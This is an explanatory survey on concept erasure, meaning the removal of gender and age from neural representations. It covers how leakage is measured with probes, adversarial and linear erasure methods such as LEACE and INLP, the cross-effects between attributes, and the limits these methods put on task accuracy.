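# Removing several sensitive attributes from a neural representation at once: cross-effects between gender and age, and the cost to the task

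## What it means to remove an attribute from a representation, and how success is measured

Attribute removal, also known as concept erasure, is a group of techniques for changing what a neural network's internal representation reveals about people. A network that classifies texts, recommends films or compares faces first turns each input into a representation (or embedding), a vector of usually several hundred numbers, and computes its answer from that vector. The vector tends to contain more information than the answer requires, and a second program can often use it to predict the gender or age of the person behind the input. Researchers call such a property a sensitive attribute when the system should not reveal or use it. Removal aims to make the attribute unpredictable from the vector while the network still performs its task well. Removing several attributes is harder, because making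 gender less predictable tends to change how well age can be predicted too, and performance on the task may suffer.

In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, for example, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) trained BERT-Base, a widely used text encoder, to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. They used PAN16, a collection of about 200,000 tweets labeled with the author's gender (two classes) and age (five groups). The task requires neither attribute, and the training did not use the gender or age labels. The network reached 93.5% accuracy. New classifiers trained on its representations then identified the author's gender with a score of 70.4% and the age group with 53.6%, where guessing gives 50% and 20%.

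Such traces can appear even when the dataset is balanced. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) balanced their tweets so that men and women were equally common among those with and without a mention. A classifier still recovered gender from the representation 60.1% of the time.

Fairness is one reason to remove an attribute from a representation. Leaving gender out of a lender's or employer's input data does little for fairness, since other features predict gender. Privacy is another reason. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings of medical images instead of the images, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study how a recipient could use them to infer facts that the sharing agreement never covered. Both concerns usually extend to more than one attribute, and neither applies to every input. Hauzenberger and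 colleagues point out that a model should ignore gender when a text is about a nurse or a CEO, but may need it when the text is about pregnancy. Training a separate model for every combination of removed and kept attributes would take four models for two attributes and 2ᵏ for k attributes, so there is interest in controls that users can adjust after training.

### Measuring leakage

Under Elazar and Goldberg's working definition, an attribute has leaked if one can train a classifier to predict it from the representation better than chance, and it is guarded if no classifier can do so. An experiment can only try a few classifiers, so the leakage it measures is in effect a lower bound on the true leakage.

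The experimenter first freezes the trained network, runs texts with known authors through it, and collects the vectors. The experimenter then trains a new classifier, called a probe (or, in some papers, an attacker), to predict the attribute from those vectors. The probe's score on texts it did not train on is the measure of leakage. If the network were not frozen, the score would partly measure what the network could still learn about gender. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained five two-layer probes for up to 40 passes over the data and reported the best.

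Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the age groups differ in size. If 80% of the tweets came from one group, a probe that always predicted that group would score 80% without detecting anything about age. Balanced accuracy avoids this by computing the accuracy within each class and averaging the results. The same probe would get 100% on one age group and 0% on the other four, which averages to 20%, the chance level for five classes. The chance level for two classes is 50%.

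Raw scores for gender and age are therefore not comparable, and the comparison should use each score's distance from chance, or above-chance leakage. For example, if a probe scores 55% on gender, where chance is 50%, and 30% on age, where chance is 20%, the leakage is 5 points for gender and 10 for age.

| | Probe score | Chance | Above-chance leakage | Share of the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
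| Gender, invented example | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 10% |
| Age, invented example | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 12.5% |
| Gender, mention task | 70.4% | 50% | 20.4 points | 41% |
| Age, mention task | 53.6% | 20% | 33.6 points | 42% |

The last column shows why even this measure calls for some caution. A perfect probe would score 50 points above chance on gender and 80 on age. Subtracting chance therefore gives the two attributes a common zero but not a common maximum, and one point is a larger share of the maximum for gender than for age. In the tweet case, age leaks far more than gender in points, but about equally as a share of the maximum.

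Leakage figures also vary between studies of the same task. In *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, trained BERT-Base on the same tweet task. They trained five probes for 30 passes and averaged the results, where the earlier study took the best probe. Gender leakage was almost unchanged at 69.6%, but age leakage was 42.3% instead of 53.6%. Differences in the probing or in the training of the network itself could each account for part of that gap. The gap of eleven points is larger than many effects that removal studies report, so comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable than comparisons across papers. Studies also define chance differently. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026)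 use plain accuracy and set chance at the share of the largest class.

### Adversarial removal

One family of methods removes the attribute while the network trains. The network gets an extra classifier, the adversary, which trains to predict the attribute from the representation, while the encoder (the part that produces the representation) trains to make the adversary fail. With gender and age there are two adversaries, and the encoder's training minimises

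L(task) − λ₁ · L(gender) − λ₂ · L(age)

where each L is a loss, a number that grows as the corresponding classifier's predictions get worse. The minus signs reward the encoder for bad predictions of gender and age. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the removal strength for each attribute. Each adversary meanwhile minimises its own loss in the ordinary way.

The usual implementation is the gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced to make image features insensitive to the dataset an image came from. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder. A single run of standard training therefore updates the adversary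 to predict gender better and the encoder to make those predictions worse. The gradients from the task and from both attributes all act on the same encoder weights.

Elazar and Goldberg showed that a representation can encode an attribute even when the adversary trained to detect it scores no better than chance (50%). In their mention task, the gender adversary ended near chance, but a probe of the same architecture, trained afterwards on the frozen vectors, reached 58.5%, compared with 60.1% when no adversary was used. They suspected that the encoder had removed the attribute only from the examples it trained on, so they trained and scored new probes entirely within that training data. If overfitting were the explanation, those scores should have fallen to 50%, but they stayed between 58.1% and 64.3% across the tasks and attributes. For race, the remaining signal seemed to come partly from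 rare words, which had received few updates.

Stronger adversarial training does not reliably remove the attribute. Larger λ, bigger adversaries and groups of several adversaries all helped in some settings but not in others, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier in the same study never did better than chance. The practical lesson, which has held up well, is that the adversary's own score is not evidence of removal, so researchers have to check the result with a newly trained probe.

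### Linear erasure

The other family does not change the network but edits its output vectors with a fixed formula. The standard example is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). They proved that no linear classifier can predict the attribute with lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. This holds for any convex loss, the kind that logistic regression minimises. Having equal class averages is in turn equivalent to every coordinate of the vector having zero covariance with the attribute. To guard gender against linear classifiers, it is therefore enough to make the average vector for women equal to the average vector for men.

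Many edits would do that, including setting every vector to zero. LEACE is the linear edit (strictly an affine one, since it also allows a constant shift) that moves the vectors least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector over everyone. The matrix W "whitens" the data by rescaling and rotating the vectors until all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the attribute, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. Of the 768 directions in a BERT-Base vector, this removes at most one for a binary attribute and at most four for five age groups.

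The guarantee is exact but narrow. For example, a representation might consist of a single number that is 0 for every woman and either −1 or +1, equally often, for men. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, and a logistic regression will give everyone the same answer. A classifier that checks the distance from zero gets everyone right. Even a threshold set by hand at 0.5 would score 75% in balanced accuracy, because the guarantee covers expected loss and not accuracy.

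The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. He et al. note that a linear probe performs at chance on that data by construction, so this result is no evidence of how well the eraser works on new inputs.

Nonlinear probes find information that linear erasure leaves behind, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also stresses. Akbari and colleagues used BERT representations to test several methods designed to stop such probes, each time taking the result of the strongest of various nonlinear probes. After the best earlier method, the strongest probe still scored 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and set-up. Their own method, Obliviator, repeatedly retrains a small encoder to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that captures nonlinear as well as linear relations. It brought the probes down to about chance, with a loss in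 task performance that varied considerably with the data and the language model.

### Leakage, task performance and fair decisions

Leakage is a property of the representation. Task performance is how often the system gets its job right, and fairness concerns how its decisions, including its mistakes, are distributed across groups. Researchers who remove attributes often measure leakage and hope that reducing it will improve fairness.

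Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) set out the common definitions of fairness in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* Demographic parity requires the system to give a positive answer equally often in each group. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the system should, for example, recognise the same share of female surgeons as of male surgeons. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates.

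An experiment by Belrose and colleagues shows that fairness can change while leakage stays the same. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference in true positive rates between men and women shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the same erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the difference grew to 0.158. The leakage of gender was identical in both cases because the representation had not changed.

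When a sensitive attribute is associated with the task label, a useful classifier on a representation that contains no information about the attribute must have unequal error rates across groups. Suppose 80% of the men in a dataset are surgeons and 20% of the women are. A classifier with equal error rates correctly labels a share t of the surgeons in each group and wrongly labels a share f of the others as surgeons. It therefore labels 0.8t + 0.2f of the men and 0.2t + 0.8f of the women as surgeons, a difference of 0.6(t − f). If the representation contains no information about gender, this difference must be zero, so t = f, and the classifier labels surgeons and non-surgeons as surgeons at the same rate. He and colleagues prove the general result and a version for linear scores.

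With balanced data, the three fairness criteria no longer have to conflict, and Elazar and Goldberg state that a guarded classifier satisfies all of them in their balanced set-up. But a counterexample from He and colleagues shows that balance and zero leakage are not enough by themselves. Suppose the task label and the attribute are two independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they differ. That bit alone carries no information about the attribute, yet a classifier that used it as its answer would be right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. Among inputs with the same task label, the bit reveals the attribute completely, which is called conditional leakage. An ordinary probe would miss this and perform at chance, because it pools all the labels.

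*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee equalised odds for arbitrary tasks, so a developer cannot make a representation fair once and rely on it for any later task.

Shen and colleagues compared several kinds of debiasing method on tweet sentiment and on professions, and found no correlation between low leakage and equal true positive rates. One of these methods deliberately gives the model the demographic label to make its predictions fairer. Masoudian and colleagues, who could vary the removal strength gradually, found that the gap in true positive rates narrowed only slightly as leakage fell, on both biographies and hate-speech data.

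## Why removing one attribute changes the leakage of another

A method for removing gender does nothing to preserve information about age, so it can change age leakage too. This can happen because gender and age are correlated among the people in the data, because the network uses the same features for both, or because the method removes more information than it needs to. Any of these can lower a probe's score for age by the same amount, so the score alone does not identify the cause. Further measurements can distinguish the causes, which have different remedies.

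### Correlated labels

Suppose a dataset has as many men as women, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women are old. The network represents each person by a gender number (+1 for men, −1 for women) and an age number (+1 for old people, −1 for young people). If an eraser deleted only the gender number, a linear classifier could still use the age number to guess gender, because it averages +0.6 among men and −0.6 among women. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it also shifts the age number down by 0.6 for men and up by 0.6 for women. It calculates the shift from the gender number in the vector, so it does not need anyone's label.

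| | Age number before | Age number after |
|---|---|---|
| Old man | +1 | +0.4 |
| Young man | −1 | −1.6 |
| Old woman | +1 | +1.6 |
| Young woman | −1 | −0.4 |

Old men and young women, who make up 80% of this dataset, used to be 2 apart and are now 0.8 apart. Old women and young men are now 3.2 apart, and two people of the same gender but different ages are still 2 apart. Because real vectors contain noise, an age probe will now confuse old men with young women more often, so age leakage falls. The sign of this mechanism is that age is as easy to read as before among men alone or women alone.

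He and colleagues derived this pattern in general and tested it on 85 pairs of binary attributes of celebrity faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image encoders. They erased one attribute of each pair with LEACE and trained probes for the other. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it (chance is 0.5). In the most strongly associated third of pairs, comparisons between faces that differed in the erased attribute accounted for a drop of 0.031 to 0.039 in the linear probe's AUROC, depending on the encoder. Over all 85 pairs, they accounted for a drop of 0.011 to 0.014. These comparisons made up about four fifths of the total drop in the strongly associated third, and less than half of it in the weakly associated third.

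Nonlinear probes lost at most 0.003 on the same comparisons, even in the strongly associated third. LEACE had mostly hidden the other attribute from linear probes but left it in the vector.

The same study splits the signal that a linear eraser deletes into a part that exists only because of the correlation and a part that does not. With two age groups, it is

Cov(x, gender) = (1 − q) c_young + q c_old + q(1 − q)(p_old − p_young)(μ_old − μ_young)

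Here q is the share of old people. Within each age group, c is the covariance between the vector and gender, p is the share of men, and μ is the average vector. The last term is zero when both age groups contain the same share of men. LEACE deletes the direction of the whole sum. Task-conditional LEACE, a variant by He et al., deletes c_young and c_old and leaves the last term in place.

Comparing the two erasers directly tests the role of correlated labels. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, the variant avoided about two thirds of the loss. In the third with the weakest association, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, presumably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. The planned test over all 85 pairs narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence for an advantage is limited to strong associations. The variant also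 has a drawback when both attributes are sensitive, because by design a linear probe can still infer gender from the age information in the vector.

### Shared features

Cross-effects can also occur when gender and age are independent in the data. Suppose the representation is a single coordinate equal to gender plus age, each coded as +1 or −1. It is 2 for old men, −2 for young women and 0 for everyone else. If the four groups are equally common, the best probe predicts either attribute with 75% accuracy. The coordinate averages +1 for men and −1 for women, so LEACE has to make it constant to remove gender, and accuracy drops to 50% for both gender and age.

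Rebalancing the data would not help, because the labels are already independent. Age is also lost within each gender. Before the removal, the coordinate perfectly separated old men (2) from young men (0), but afterwards it has the same value for both.

Erasing gender need not remove age, even when one feature mixes the two, if the representation also encodes age elsewhere. If a second coordinate encodes age alone, subtracting it from the mixed coordinate isolates gender, and LEACE can delete gender and keep age intact. Whether the two can be separated depends on the whole representation, and therefore on the network. Akbari and colleagues found that their nonlinear eraser, Obliviator, preserved more task information in the representations of more capable models, which disentangle attributes better. The labels do not change with the model, so weaker correlation between them cannot explain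 the improvement.

Correlated labels are hard to separate from shared features in practice because the correlation can produce those features. A network that trains on text in which gender and age are correlated may learn features that mix them, and those features remain when someone later fits an eraser on balanced data. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, name both data correlation and superposition as sources of side effects. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

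Avitan and colleagues' experiment shows how large the combined effect of label correlation and overlap inside the network can be. They erased each of 40 face attributes in turn and measured the accuracy lost on five others, either the five most correlated with the erased attribute or the five least correlated. Their best method could erase 39 of the 40 while lowering average accuracy on the five least correlated attributes by no more than one point. When they used the five most correlated attributes instead, that number fell to 19, and Obliviator's fell from 15 to 2. But they sorted the attributes by label correlation and treated it as a proxy for overlap, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

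### Unselective removal

A method can also lower age leakage by compressing the representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes an eraser, LEOPARD, that makes an attribute harder to recover the fewer dimensions it keeps. If it keeps too few, such a projection will also lose information about age, even if age is unrelated to gender. Adversarial removal has a similar weakness because no term in its training loss rewards the encoder for keeping age, and the encoder can make the gender adversary fail by discarding everything the task does not need.

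If this mechanism is at work, unrelated attributes also become harder to predict, and deleting the same number of random directions does similar damage. Deleting k random directions from a 768-dimensional vector removes, on average, k/768 of the squared length of any other signal. LEACE deletes only one direction for gender, which corresponds to 0.13%, far too little to noticeably change a probe's accuracy.

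Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out* (2020), is different. It trains a linear classifier for the attribute, projects the vectors so that this classifier no longer works, and repeats with a new classifier. *LEACE* reports an experiment with 18 parts of speech in which twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of BERT's dimensions, while the LEACE method deleted 17. Deleting 360 dimensions at random would remove 47% of the squared length of every signal.

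The same paper used random deletion as a control. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so compression cannot explain the damage in that case. For adversarial removal, the corresponding control is a network trained for the same length of time with the adversary's weight λ set to zero.

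Avitan and colleagues provide evidence that the selectivity of the edit matters by itself. Their method estimates the directions in which natural representations vary and restricts each edit to them. They compared it with a version that makes edits of similar average strength in any direction, using the same labels and original vectors. Across 39 combinations of a language model and an attribute, the restricted version caused at most one point of damage in 33, while the unrestricted version did so in 20. The restricted version also left less of the target attribute, 1.6 points above the majority-class baseline instead of 5.7.

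### Removal strength and the angle between two attributes

For linear erasure, a single angle describes the combined effect of correlated labels and shared features. After whitening, which gives all directions equal variance, the covariances between gender and the coordinates of the representation form one vector, and those for age form another. The cosine of the angle between these vectors equals the correlation between the best linear predictions of gender and age from the representation. That correlation can be high because the labels are correlated or because both predictions rely on the same features, and the angle does not distinguish between these causes.

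Suppose that the arrows are 30 degrees apart and that each has length 1, measured relative to its own starting value. (If the lengths were literally 1 in whitened coordinates, a linear formula could predict both attributes perfectly, and the labels themselves would have a correlation of 0.87.) The age arrow then has a component of cos 30° = 0.87 along the gender direction and a component of sin 30° = 0.5 at right angles to it. Removing gender with strength s shrinks everything along the gender direction by the factor 1 − s and leaves the rest alone. By Pythagoras, the remaining age signal is

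√((1 − s)² cos² 30° + sin² 30°)

| Removal strength s for gender | Gender signal | Age signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Fully removing gender halves the age signal. Turning the gender control back from 1 to 0.5 raises the age signal from 0.5 to 0.66, even if no age setting changes. Full removal of gender would leave 0.87 of the age signal at an angle of 60 degrees, and all of it at 90 degrees.

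The eraser destroys information only at s = 1. In the intermediate rows, it shrinks one component of the vector, which can be reversed. At s = 0.5, for example, doubling that component restores the original vector. A linear probe trained on the partly erased vectors can learn to do this, so with enough data and no penalty on large weights, it will predict both attributes as well as before. The signal lengths are a better guide to what a fixed classifier, such as the trained layers that follow, or a probe with limited training will pick up. With a strong, newly trained probe, leakage should stay high over most of the range and drop near s = 1.

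*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that in image generators, too, the damage to other concepts depends on how strongly a method erases the target and how entangled those concepts are with it. Some methods for erasing "horse" still let the generator draw horses when the prompt mentions a jockey. Methods that prevent this also degrade pictures of donkeys and zebras. The jockey case roughly corresponds to correlated labels, because jockeys appear alongside horses, and the donkey case to shared features, because donkeys look like horses.

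When both attributes are binary, the share of age lost by removing gender equals the share of gender lost by removing age. With five age groups, the two shares can differ. Age can then occupy up to four directions, and removing gender deletes at most one of them. Removing age deletes all four, and gender disappears completely if its direction lies in the space they span. If an experiment finds that removing one attribute greatly affects the other but the reverse effect is small, the result is therefore consistent with simple linear overlap.

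### Joint and sequential erasure

To remove both attributes, one can fit a single eraser for both or apply two erasers in turn. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) use linear classifiers to remove them jointly. They stack the weights of the gender and age classifiers into one matrix and keep only the part of each vector that doesn't affect any classifier's output. This method doesn't require the gender and age directions to be perpendicular, and the classifiers can train in parallel.

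*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does much the same for several concepts in an image generator. The method takes the first concept's direction, then the part of the second direction perpendicular to the first, and so on, and subtracts the vector's component along each. This assumes that no concept's direction is a combination of the others. Wang and colleagues found that subtracting the full component sometimes removed too much unrelated content, so they made the strength of the subtraction depend on how closely each word of the prompt resembles the target.

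Applying two separately fitted erasers in sequence can leave some of the second attribute behind. In the 30-degree example, suppose that a gender eraser and an age eraser are each fitted on the original vectors, and the gender eraser is applied first. It reduces the gender signal to 0 and the age signal to 0.5. The remaining age signal is perpendicular to the gender direction and so 60 degrees away from the direction that the age eraser removes, which means the age eraser only reduces it from 0.5 to 0.43. In the opposite order, the age signal falls to 0 and 0.43 of the gender signal remains. The result depends on the order because the two projections do not commute.

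The solution is to fit the second eraser on vectors that have already been through the first, so that it removes the age signal that remains. With full-strength linear erasure on the same data, this gives exactly the same result as joint removal, in either order. The equivalence fails if the removal is partial or the two erasers are fitted on different data, and there is no general reason to expect it from adversarial training. *LEACE* similarly warns that erasers fitted separately to each layer of an unedited network may fail in combination, so it fits them one after another.

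In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of erasure steps matters. Their method, IMSAE, removes an attribute such as gender from text representations in several languages through a series of projections, each computed from a different set of languages. Starting with all languages together and then treating each one separately reduced bias by a similar amount to the reverse order. Shao and colleagues suggest that the main bias directions are stable whatever the order.

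A simpler explanation follows from the algebra. IMSAE recomputes each projection after applying the earlier ones. If every step deletes all the directions it finds, the final projection removes their combined span, so the order cannot matter. Order could make a difference only where a step deletes some of the directions and keeps others. The result is therefore reassuring about erasers refitted at each step, but it is weak evidence about erasers fitted separately. It also concerns the order of languages, not whether gender or age should be removed first.

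Shao and colleagues give a reason to prefer several removal steps to one when the data come from different populations. Pooling all languages yields a single average direction for a binary attribute, which may differ from the correct direction for French. A linear classifier could then still find gender in the French vectors. Removing gender and age jointly does not involve this averaging, because each attribute contributes its own directions.

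### Counting directions and protecting combinations

Linear erasure makes the average representation the same for every class. The differences between k averages span at most k − 1 directions, which is why erasing 18 parts of speech removes 17 dimensions.

| What the eraser equalises | Classes | Directions deleted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 5 | 4 |
| Gender and age, each separately | 2 and 5 | 5 |
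| All combinations of gender and age | 10 | 9 |

Removing both attributes takes out 5 directions, or 4 if the gender direction already lies among the age directions. Even 9 directions are only 1.2% of the dimensions in a BERT-Base vector, so linear removal of both attributes loses too few dimensions for that loss alone to cause large cross-effects.

The difference between 5 and 9 matters because hiding gender and hiding age does not necessarily hide their combination. The coin-flip example of conditional leakage shows this if the two flips stand for gender and age (with two age groups). The representation is then one bit, say 1 for old men and young women and 0 for everyone else. No probe can predict either attribute from it better than chance, but a probe for the four combinations scores 50%, where chance is 25%. Erasing gender and age separately leaves the bit in place, while erasing the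 four combinations deletes it.

Subramanian and colleagues studied this problem with tweets whose authors had binary labels for gender, age, race and location. These labels define 80 overlapping groups when taken one, two, three or four at a time. A straightforward extension of INLP to all of these groups deleted 80 dimensions per round, and performance at detecting hate speech collapsed after four rounds. Deleting only the main direction of the stacked classifiers in each round gave a much better trade-off.

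The 80 dimensions are far more than linear erasure requires. Four binary attributes divide people into 16 basic combinations, and the average for any larger group is a weighted average of the averages for the combinations it contains. Making these 16 averages equal requires removing at most 15 directions, and it makes all 80 group averages equal too.

Whether it is worth protecting combinations of attributes as well as each attribute separately seems to depend on the data. On the hate-speech task, the original model's typical gap between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate was 0.102. Subramanian and colleagues reduced this gap to 0.076 by treating the attributes separately and to 0.054 by including all 80 groups, with F-scores of 0.73 to 0.74. When they classified biographies as those of nurses or surgeons, including combinations did not reduce the typical gap. These figures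 measure fairness, not leakage, so they are only indirect evidence about what a probe could read.

*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) tested probes for combinations of attributes. Its nonlinear method, FaRM, removed several attributes without targeting their combinations, but still reduced what the probes could learn about those combinations. The outcome in the one-bit example is therefore not necessarily typical, but developers should test for it. A probe for all ten gender-age cells would reveal it.

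### When leakage of the other attribute rises

So far, removing gender has lowered age leakage or left it unchanged. Some experiments may find an increase, but the data-processing inequality limits the possible causes, because a vector computed only from another vector cannot contain more information about age than the original. If the eraser is a fixed map applied to the finished representation, the best possible age probe cannot improve, so an increase too large to be sampling noise must have another cause.

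Adversarial removal of gender can increase the leakage of age because it retrains the encoder on the original text, which usually contains more information about age than the old vector did. If the encoder stops using gendered words to predict an occupation, for example, it might rely more on mentions of career length, which reveal age. The inequality still applies, but it now limits the age information in the new vector to what the text contains.

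The map may also use each person's label, which adds information that the vector did not contain. In a test of such a method by He and colleagues on chest X-rays, the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube and the task label was a collapsed lung. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The method subtracts from each vector whatever the patient's tube label predicts. Suppose a coordinate contains only the diagnosis, with a value of 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest. After subtraction, patients with a collapsed lung have a value of 0.12 if they have a tube and 0.89 if they do not, so the coordinate now also reveals exactly who has a tube. In the experiment, nonlinear probes that were also given the diagnosis detected the tube better after the edit than before it, by 0.066 to 0.142 in AUROC. The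 leaked attribute here was the one being removed, but a map that uses gender labels could expose age in the same way if the two are associated.

The third possibility is that the probe was too weak to recover the information before gender was removed. Suppose one coordinate equals ten times gender plus age, and another records gender alone. A well-trained linear probe can subtract ten times the second from the first to obtain age. A probe with little training, or with a penalty on large weights, may fail to do this. After LEACE has removed gender, the first coordinate equals age, and the same weak probe can recover it easily. Measured leakage therefore rises even though the vector contains no more information about age than before.

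Measured leakage can depend heavily on the probe. On face representations after erasure, He and colleagues' linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 for the erased attribute on new faces, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90 on the same vectors. A researcher should therefore try stronger probes on the original representation before concluding that removal increased age leakage.

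### A bound that treats each attribute separately

One recent theoretical result seems to point the other way. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, proves a separate limit on leakage for each attribute and concludes that suppressing leakage about one does not require giving up protection for another. The leakage in question concerns the training data as a whole. An attacker can query a model and tries to guess which of two known populations it was trained on, for example only men or only women. For each attribute k, the theorem states

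advantage(k) ≤ Δ(k) · w(k)

The advantage measures how well the attacker can distinguish the two cases. Δ(k) is the larger of two gaps between groups, the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, so it is zero under equalised odds. The weight w(k) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the two populations differ in make-up among people with the same task label.

Suppose that, among people with the same task label, the model gives a positive answer to women at rate r and to men at rate r + δ. If the share of men is higher by d in the second population, the share of women is lower by d, and the overall rate of positive answers changes by d(r + δ) − dr = dδ. The common rate r cancels, so the attacker can learn only from the unfairness δ. This proof does not depend on other attributes, so Naidu can repeat it for each one.

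The theorem shows that low leakage about gender is compatible with low leakage about age. Linear erasure is consistent with this, since joint removal reduces both signals in the 30-degree example to zero. But the theorem assumes that the model already has small gaps for every attribute at once. It does not predict how the age gap changes when a developer reduces the gender gap. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the gender gap from 0.20 to 0.05 and raises the age gap from 0.10 to 0.30, with both weights equal to 1. Both bounds hold before and after, but the guarantee for age becomes three times weaker. Because these are upper bounds, actual leakage about age can rise or fall beneath them.

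Naidu fine-tuned for one attribute at a time, so the experiments do not answer the question either. On US census data, fine-tuning for sex reduced Δ from 78.0% to 4.3%, and the difference in accuracy that the attacker exploits fell from 14.3% to 2.5%. With a fairness penalty five times as strong, that difference rose to 10.8% and exceeded the bound in 8 of 10 runs. The theorem limits differences in the rate of positive answers, but the attack compares accuracies, which can also differ because the task label is more common in one group.

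The theorem does not cover individuals or internal vectors, so it does not apply to a cross-effect in a representation, which is a measured change in what a probe can predict about individual people. Even if the theorem did apply, a lower age score after removing gender would not contradict Naidu's conclusion, because age would be better protected. The lower score is a problem mainly for someone who wanted to keep age available.

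## What removal costs the task

Removing an attribute unavoidably lowers task accuracy to some extent, because the attribute and the task label are related in the data. Any further loss depends on the removal method and the network. A short proof gives a minimum for the total error, and comparing it with measured results shows how much of the loss a better method might avoid.

### A limit set by base rates

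Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women in a dataset are surgeons, and a representation reveals nothing about gender. Any classifier that uses this representation must label the same share of men and women as surgeons. If that share is r, it differs from the true share by |r − 0.6| among men and |r − 0.4| among women, and each point of difference takes at least one point of error. Therefore

error(men) + error(women) ≥ |r − 0.6| + |r − 0.4| ≥ 0.2

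Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a representation hides the group completely, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label.

The classifier can split the 20 points between the two groups in different ways. At r = 0.5 it is wrong about at least 10% of each group, and at r = 0.6 it can be right about every man but is wrong about at least 20% of the women. If the groups are equally large, accuracy is at most 90% in both cases. If women make up only a tenth of the data, r = 0.6 lowers overall accuracy by just two points, so removal seems to have little effect on the task even though all of the errors are about women.

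Partial removal loosens the bound. The classifier's answer can serve as a guess at gender, with a balanced accuracy of 50% plus half the difference between the two groups' positive rates. So if the best possible probe scores *a* points above chance, the positive rates can differ by at most 2*a*, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus 2*a*. In the example, 5 points of leakage lower the bound from 20 points to 10, and 10 points lower it to zero.

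With complete removal, the bound is zero only if the base rates are equal, as in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets. Removal can still lower accuracy then, for example because the task and the attribute share features. The bound is a minimum for the total error. A classifier that already makes many mistakes may meet a bound of 20 points before removal, so its accuracy won't necessarily fall by that much. Equalising the positive rates will usually lower its accuracy too, because it has to change some correct answers.

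### Adding a second attribute

With two attributes, the base rates of the gender-age combinations matter as well. Here are two invented datasets with four equally large groups:

| Share of surgeons | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Old men | 70% | 70% |
| Young men | 50% | 30% |
| Old women | 50% | 30% |
| Young women | 30% | 70% |
| All men, all women | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
| All old people, all young people | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% |

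In dataset A, removing either gender or age alone gives the earlier bound of 20 points. If both are removed, the classifier's positive rate must be the same for men and women, and the same for old and young people. Adding these two equations shows that the rate must also be the same for old men and young women. These two groups have base rates of 70% and 30% respectively, so their error rates add up to at least 40 points.

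The best possible overall accuracy in dataset A is still 90% whether one removes gender alone or both attributes. When only gender is removed, a classifier can be right about all old men and all young women and make its mistakes on the other two groups. Removing age as well makes this impossible. In other datasets, removing both attributes can also lower overall accuracy. The simplest case is a task that depends on age but not on gender. If the base rates are 50% for both genders but 70% for old people and 30% for young people, removing gender may not lower accuracy at all, while removing age as well limits it to 80%.

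Dataset B has a bound of zero for gender and for age, even if the representation hides both. But if it must also hide the combination, all four groups need the same positive rate, and accuracy is at most 80%. Protecting combinations can therefore lower accuracy substantially even when protecting each attribute need not lower it at all. Protecting combinations can never reduce the largest bound between two groups, because a group's base rate is an average over its subgroups, so the base rates of some two subgroups must differ by at least as much as those of the groups.

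### Hiding everything except the task

A stricter goal is for the representation to reveal nothing about any attribute beyond what the task label reveals. Researchers call this least privilege, after the rule in computer security that a program should get only the access it needs. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved that, under realistic assumptions about the data, no representation can both meet this goal and be highly useful for its task.

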